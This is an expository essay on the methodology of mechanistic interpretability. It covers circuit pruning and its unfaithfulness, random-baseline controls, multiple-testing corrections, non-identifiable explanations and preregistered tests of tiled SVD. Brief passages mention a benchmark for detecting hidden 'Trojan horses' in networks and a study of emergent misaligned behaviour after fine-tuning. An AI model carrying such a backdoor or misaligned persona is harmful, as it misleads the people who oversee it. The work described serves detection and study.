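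Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Their pruning method learns which nodes to keep and freezes every other node at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The method is trained to keep both the task loss and the circuit small. At the same loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a comparable dense model. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model badly damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also warned that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

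Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the real task, the model should say "she" after a phrase such as "when Rita" and an action. In the nonsense version, the correct answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. No sensible model of English does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size is somewhat informative, but pruning can clearly find a small, accurate circuit for a mechanism the model doesn't have.

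The circuits for real tasks also differed from the models they came from. In one case, the full model's attention head attended from the last word to the name, as expected. Pruning removed the nodes that direct attention, so the head in the circuit attended to every word equally. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names. In another case, a node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names after pruning. Someone who labelled the node from the pruned circuit would have described a function that it doesn't have in the full model.

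Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match the first name. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by looking at the second name and giving the opposite pronoun. The opposite-pronoun rule always fails when both names have the same gender, while the full model was right on about 81% of such sentences. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting point, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, which showed that the same procedure had found different algorithms in different runs.

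Layer normalisation is part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then enlarges whatever is left. A few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer can therefore look sufficient. When Drori held the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger model but worse in the smaller one.

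As Drori says, the results count more against the pruning method than against sparse training. They don't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Zeroing them gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought it might have made the circuits less faithful. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar problems and recommended removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, as VPD does with its parts.

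Transcoders can mislead for a related reason. The informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares them to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a toy model of logical operations, where the transcoders replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations. For example, a model might first compute "a and b" and then combine the result with c. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, a single feature can compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is 1 only when all three are 1. This feature always gives the right answer but leaves out the intermediate step of computing "a and b".

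### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect in research is the mistake of searching where it is easiest to look. The name comes from an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. Sharkey and colleagues call this mistake "streetlight interpretability". One of them, Stephen Casper of MIT, had made the criticism in detail in a 2023 series of posts, which he discussed on a podcast with Filan (2023).

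Casper argued that researchers kept choosing tasks for which a person could easily guess the algorithm. People use neural networks for tasks that nobody can program by hand, so he doubted that explaining easy tasks would help with dangerous failures. Papers also seldom explained the choice of task, and readers couldn't tell how many others the researchers had tried. He similarly complained that published pictures of what neurons respond to looked clearer than a typical sample. Three years before Drori's experiments, he warned that a subnetwork that performs a task by itself may not perform it inside the full model. He wanted tests with practical stakes, and helped develop a benchmark that measures whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden in networks.

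Gao and colleagues' work partly fits this description. They interpreted three circuits in detail, spent about a day on each, and say they chose them because they seemed simple. Their interpretations may be correct, but these circuits are poor evidence of how many of the model's other circuits would be as clear.

Some readers defended simple tasks, saying that many scientific theories began with toy problems and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms could pay off in ways that are hard to predict. Casper accepted that this was possible and said he had no objection to exploratory work if researchers presented it as such. But after about six years of research on circuits, he saw no clear trend towards tools that could compete with other methods. Another reader thought that he asked for too much automation, because human judgement is very useful and human labour only needs to grow far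 more slowly than the network.

Google DeepMind's team later came closer to Casper's position. Neel Nanda and his colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long reasoning and complex environments. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said it is very easy to fool yourself in research and that an objective task helps prevent this. He still saw a place for curiosity-driven research. Practical tasks address Casper's complaint about relevance, but researchers who use them are still looking for problems they have already thought of.

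### Predictions that could have failed

In a large model, a known behaviour may be the only practical place to start. Gao and colleagues think their circuit for nested lists would be hard to trace without examples of the task, even though their model is small and sparse. Their simplified account of the circuit uses six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. It leaves out another 59 attention channels and neurons, which add 1,217 connections.

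The same circuit shows how an expectation can lead to a fair test. According to Gao and colleagues, one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head chooses "]]" if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly chooses "]]". If the list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly choose "]". The model should wrongly choose "]]" for a flat list if a comment before it contains unmatched brackets, since three open brackets in 15 tokens also average 0.2.

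The model made both mistakes. The researchers confirmed the effect of long lists in the full, unpruned model, where the errors varied with the size of the signal the circuit uses. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. That could mean they average brackets too, or only that long lists are hard for small models. The link between the errors and the signal is therefore the better evidence for the circuit.

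Prior knowledge also helped Makelov and colleagues find a direction they could trust. They knew from earlier work which heads use the position of the repeated name, so they calculated the direction in the residual stream that would most change where those heads attend. Although they didn't train it to change the model's answer, patching along it switched the model's preference 45.1% of the time, and 40.6% of the time without its disconnected part.

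Selection becomes circular when researchers choose parts because they produce the expected answer, then cite that answer as evidence that they chose the right parts. To judge a result, researchers can ask how likely it would have been if the hypothesis were false. Suppose pruning finds a small, accurate circuit 95% of the time when the model has the expected mechanism and 90% of the time when it doesn't. Finding such a circuit is then almost no evidence for the mechanism. But if a predicted mistake would occur 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time when it is false, seeing the mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by eight.

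A hypothesis can come from anywhere, including a hunch or a striking example, as long as researchers then test it on cases that didn't suggest it. Rival hypotheses must also predict different results for those cases. In Drori's experiment, any number of new sentences with one male and one female name would have supported both pronoun rules equally well. Drori needed sentences with two names of the same gender to tell which rule a circuit had learned.

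## Testing a selection rule before trusting its results

If a selection rule works, the parts it picks should make more sense, or matter more to the network, than other parts would. Even if the picked parts score highly, researchers need to compare their score with that of parts chosen at random from the same pool.

### Comparing the rule with a blind choice

In an invented example, a researcher takes the 50 strongest write directions of a trained matrix, and a labeller judges 38 of them interpretable. The researcher then draws 50 random mixes of the directions that the matrix can write, and the same labeller judges 30 of those interpretable. Evidently, most directions in this part of the residual stream make some sense however they are chosen. The selection rule therefore yields only 38 − 30 = 8 more interpretable directions than random choice.

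Even the gap of 8 is uncertain, because a rule no better than a blind choice would produce a gap of 8 or more in its favour about 5% of the time. If each side had 200 directions and the percentages stayed the same, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

If the researcher had instead used a matrix of random Gaussian numbers as the control, as the 2022 study of GPT-2 did, and the labeller had found themes in 2 of its 50 directions, the gap would have grown to 36. But blind picks from the trained matrix beat the Gaussian ones by 28, so most of that gap reflects the difference between a trained matrix and an untrained one, and picking directions at random would also seem to work very well against this control.

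In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer comparison on real weights. Their method estimates which words each column of a weight matrix promotes or suppresses, after following its effect through the later layers. They used these estimates to choose columns linked to a factual concept, then edited them to change the model's answers. As a control, they edited the same number of random columns. At the most effective settings, edits meant to remove a concept worked in 61 of 66 cases, and edits meant to replace it with another worked in 23. Removing an answer is easier because any edit that damages the model enough will do it. Measuring the rule's contribution to the 61 successes therefore requires subtracting the number achieved by editing random columns.

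### Controls that are too easy or too hard

An ideal control shares every property of the rule's picks except the one under test. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of methods for steering models, notes that a uniformly random direction preserves "nothing but scale", so it also draws random directions from the eight main directions of variation in the activations. As another control, it rebuilds the steering direction from the original pairs of examples after randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference.

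According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a control that uses a random direction with the same spread as the activations tests whether any typical direction would have the same effect. Shuffling the labels instead tests whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the effect.

A shuffling test can also be too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts in networks that solve equations. Shuffling a concept's values across points in space destroys its smoothness, so every smooth concept passed the test. The study instead compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, which also compute smooth functions.

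Other controls make the rule look worse than it is. Real activations occupy only part of activation space, and pushing them outside that part can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the feature under study. A random direction might then have a larger effect than the right one. To avoid this, *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) compares each SAE feature with 20 others from the same dictionary, applied at the same strength.

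Matching the spread of the activations can fail too. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found a coordinate in a Qwen model that accounted for 59% of the variation in the residual stream. Random directions matched to the activations' spread nearly all pointed along this coordinate, so they were almost indistinguishable from one another and no real direction could stand out from them. The main remedy was to rescale every coordinate to the same spread.

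Reblitz-Richardson recommends first running the test on a case that should pass. In OLMo-3, directions known to concern morality should have scored high for fit with the subspace that such directions define. But at the token where the model decides whether to refuse a request, they scored 0.40–0.47, below the random control's 95th percentile of 0.557. A low score for another direction at that token would therefore have been uninformative.

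A control can also randomise part of the method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or kept close to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. These results, like Heap and colleagues' earlier comparison with random transformers, suggest that such scores depend only weakly on what the SAE or the model has learned.

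### Testing many directions at once

In a 2022 study, researchers labelled 960 directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 medium. If none of these directions had a real meaning, and each had a 5% chance of passing some test by luck, about 960 × 0.05 = 48 would still pass, which is more than enough examples for a paper.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 960 directions, each would need a p-value below 0.05/960, or about 0.00005. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies this correction when testing many connections in a circuit. The correction makes false positives rare, but it also rejects many directions whose effects are real but weak.

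A less strict option is to report the number of directions expected to pass by chance next to the number that did pass. If 300 of the 960 directions pass, chance could account for about one in six of them, but if only 60 pass, it could account for most. Either way, readers need to know how many directions the researchers tried, including those they left out of the paper.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

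*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the brain-scan experiment, includes a small demonstration with BERT. Meloux and colleagues gave the model random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, also predicted this with some success. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence, and a word like "dreadful" is a good clue to the reviewer's opinion.

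The paper's direct remedy is to run the same method on many copies of the network with fresh random weights. If there are B copies, the chance of doing as well as the trained network by luck is estimated as

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Meloux and colleagues applied this test to probes on trained BERT, using 20 random copies. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers passed the test.

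A failure on this test is hard to interpret. With 20 random copies, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or 4.8%, and it rises to 9.5% if a single copy matches the trained network. So the sentiment result doesn't prove that training added nothing, and the later layers did show an upward trend. Using the test with a Bonferroni correction for 960 directions would require at least 19,199 copies.

Meloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very low bar. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, much as a poll is an estimate of how people will vote. Researchers would first specify three things:

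- the questions that the explanation should answer, such as what happens to the output when someone ablates a given head;
- the kinds of explanation they will consider, such as circuits or linear probes;
- a measure of how wrong an answer is.

The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions, and a method with limited data can only estimate which one that is. So the paper recommends that researchers report a range of explanations that fit the evidence, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of a single explanation. It also recommends testing findings against explicit alternative accounts of the computation, the simplest of which is a random network.

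Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured some of this uncertainty for circuits in GPT-2 small and two small Llama models. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number of distinct connections across both. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 60 in common, would score 60/140, or 0.43.

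Small changes to the prompts or the settings produced very different circuits. Some of the variation arose before any search, because the exact effect of a single connection differed greatly between prompts. A rule that ranks parts by their average effect has the same problem. Resampling can reveal it with little compute, but a stable result can still be wrong, because even a rule that always chose the first 50 neurons would be perfectly stable.

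### Several explanations of one behaviour

If several explanations fit any possible data equally well, collecting more data can't show which one is right. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

The main example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be described as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Both descriptions always give the same output but use different intermediate results, so they are different claims about what the neurons do.

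The researchers first tested each of the network's possible circuits with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. Next they worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

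Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five increased the ambiguity, raising the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models learn many tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but they are also far larger, and nobody can count their explanations this way.

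Part of the ambiguity comes from lenient tests. A circuit only had to work when the rest of the network was deleted, and some of the 85 would probably fail a stricter test with random or adversarial removals. But the 159 matches had already passed every possible swap of intermediate values. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since Méloux and colleagues see no reason to reject a quite different explanation just because it has one more node.

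Two selection rules could pick different weights that pass the same tests. One response is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful for prediction or control. This is reasonable when the goal is to edit a model, but it is not enough to support a claim to have found the weights responsible for a behaviour.

Flexible searches make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied a more general form of distributed alignment search. The search learns to map a layer's activations to new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each step of a proposed algorithm. The network counts as matching the algorithm if patching those coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

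Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can lead to every output;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

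The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But the researchers did learn such maps in experiments on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, using sentences in which one person gives something to another. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

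These scores came from inputs kept out of the search, so testing on new sentences didn't reveal the problem, but running the same search on a random network did. Restricting the search to linear maps makes a good match more informative, but only if the network stores information linearly.

### Tiled SVD and its 182 passes

Preregistration means fixing the rule, the measurements and the passing thresholds before seeing the results. Manvi and Tajreen (2026) describe their tests in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* as preregistered. Their rule divides a weight matrix into blocks of neighbouring columns and applies SVD to each block. An MLP writing matrix in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 columns, one per neuron, which makes 18 blocks of 512 columns. Keeping the two strongest read–write pairs from each block gives 36 pairs.

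The researchers tested seven matrices in each of the model's 26 layers, or 182 cases, on about 16,000 tokens of text. Their main measure is the share of a layer's output that lies along a pair's write direction, minus the share along a random direction. All 182 cases passed these checks:

| Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| A1 | The pairs capture more of the output than random directions, by a margin of 0.005 or less |
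| A2 | They do no worse than the longest single columns, within 0.002 |
| A3 | A mathematical identity of SVD holds for 90% of pairs, or is only weakly related to the main measure |
| A4 | They do about as well as pairs from an SVD of the whole matrix, or better |
| B1 | They rebuild the output better than random directions, and extra pairs add little |
| C1 | Adding a write direction changes token scores roughly as the output matrix predicts |

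The most informative comparison is with ordinary SVD, which takes pairs from the whole matrix. In the MLP writing matrix of layer 6, the tiled pairs scored 0.107 on average and the ordinary SVD pairs scored 0.016. In the last layer, both scored 0.013.

The other checks are easier to pass. A random direction in a 2,304-dimensional output captures about 0.0004 of it, so A1 requires little more than some connection with the output. Manvi and Tajreen point out that the identity in A3 almost always holds by construction. A direction can pass C1 with a rank correlation of 0.05, or with two tokens in common between two lists of 20. C1 applies only to matrices that write to the residual stream from layer 6 onwards, which are 40 of the 182 cases. The paper reports no version of C1 with random directions. Near the end of the model, adding almost any direction should change the scores roughly as the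 output matrix predicts, so C1 gives more evidence about how to read a direction than about which one to choose.

The testing program also tries several block sizes and keeps the best passing result. If a case had an even chance of passing each time, four independent attempts would raise its chance of passing at least once to 94%. Two kinds of matrix failed in their original form, so the researchers replaced them with versions adjusted to the text, which account for 52 of the passes. The paper gives no date or public record for the preregistration, and the researchers justify exempting the early layers from C1 with results from the same experiment.

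A more basic weakness is that the rule depends on how a layer's neurons are numbered. Renumbering them doesn't change what the network computes, but it changes which neurons share a block and therefore changes the pairs. The main measure also gives higher scores to directions that are common in the output, whether or not later layers use them, so a form of PCA applied directly to the output would score highest by design.

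The suite can therefore distinguish tiled SVD from random directions, and judging by the size of the scores, tiled SVD does better than ordinary SVD on this measure. Because the rule passed everywhere, the passes can't show where it works well. They would be stronger evidence if the same suite rejected cases that ought to fail, such as a copy of Gemma with random weights, or pairs from one layer scored on the output of another. Manvi and Tajreen make modest claims for their pairs and don't say that people can read them as concepts.

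Other preregistered studies have reported failures. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers archived their thresholds before collecting data, and all three tests in the first stage failed. They kept the thresholds and used the failures to design the next stage. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, so a broken measurement can't count as a success.

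### A sequence of checks

These problems suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to test a selection rule:

1. Fix the rule, the number of parts to inspect and the pass marks before reading any results. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) did this with six predictions for each model, and gave each one a single chance on new data. This prevents researchers from moving the goalposts, but it can't make an easy test harder.

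2. Draw many control sets from the same matrix, matched in number and size. If the rule involves a search, run the same search on random networks too. This shows whether the rule beats a blind choice. It can't exclude differences that nobody matched, such as how much the model uses each direction.

3. Mix the rule's picks with the controls, and hide which is which from the labeller. In the invented example, the labeller would see 100 directions in random order. Blind labelling removes favouritism towards the rule's picks, but a labeller who finds themes everywhere will still find them everywhere, in both groups.

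4. Use each label to predict what will happen on inputs that played no part in choosing or labelling the direction. This catches explanations that fit only the original examples. It can't reveal a behaviour that the new inputs never trigger, and a label can predict activations well even if the model ignores them.

5. Change the chosen parts and the controls by the same amount, and compare the effects. This can show that the picks affect behaviour, though not that the model normally uses them in that way or that no other set would do. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a random subspace of the same size during fine-tuning had almost no effect on misaligned behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the random subspace may simply be one that the model hardly uses, and that they tried only one.

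6. Try the rule on a case with a planted answer, such as a known change from fine-tuning or a toy model with a known mechanism. This is the only check in which researchers can count both what the rule found and what it missed.

Tests on artificial data with known features have revealed failures that did not show up in other scores. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in these activations, which would usually be considered a good result. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

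Shi and colleagues ran three strict tests on two circuits that people had built into models by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. Both hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none. The tests can therefore identify a clean circuit. But a selection rule that finds hand-built circuits may still do badly on a trained language model, whose mechanisms may be less clean.
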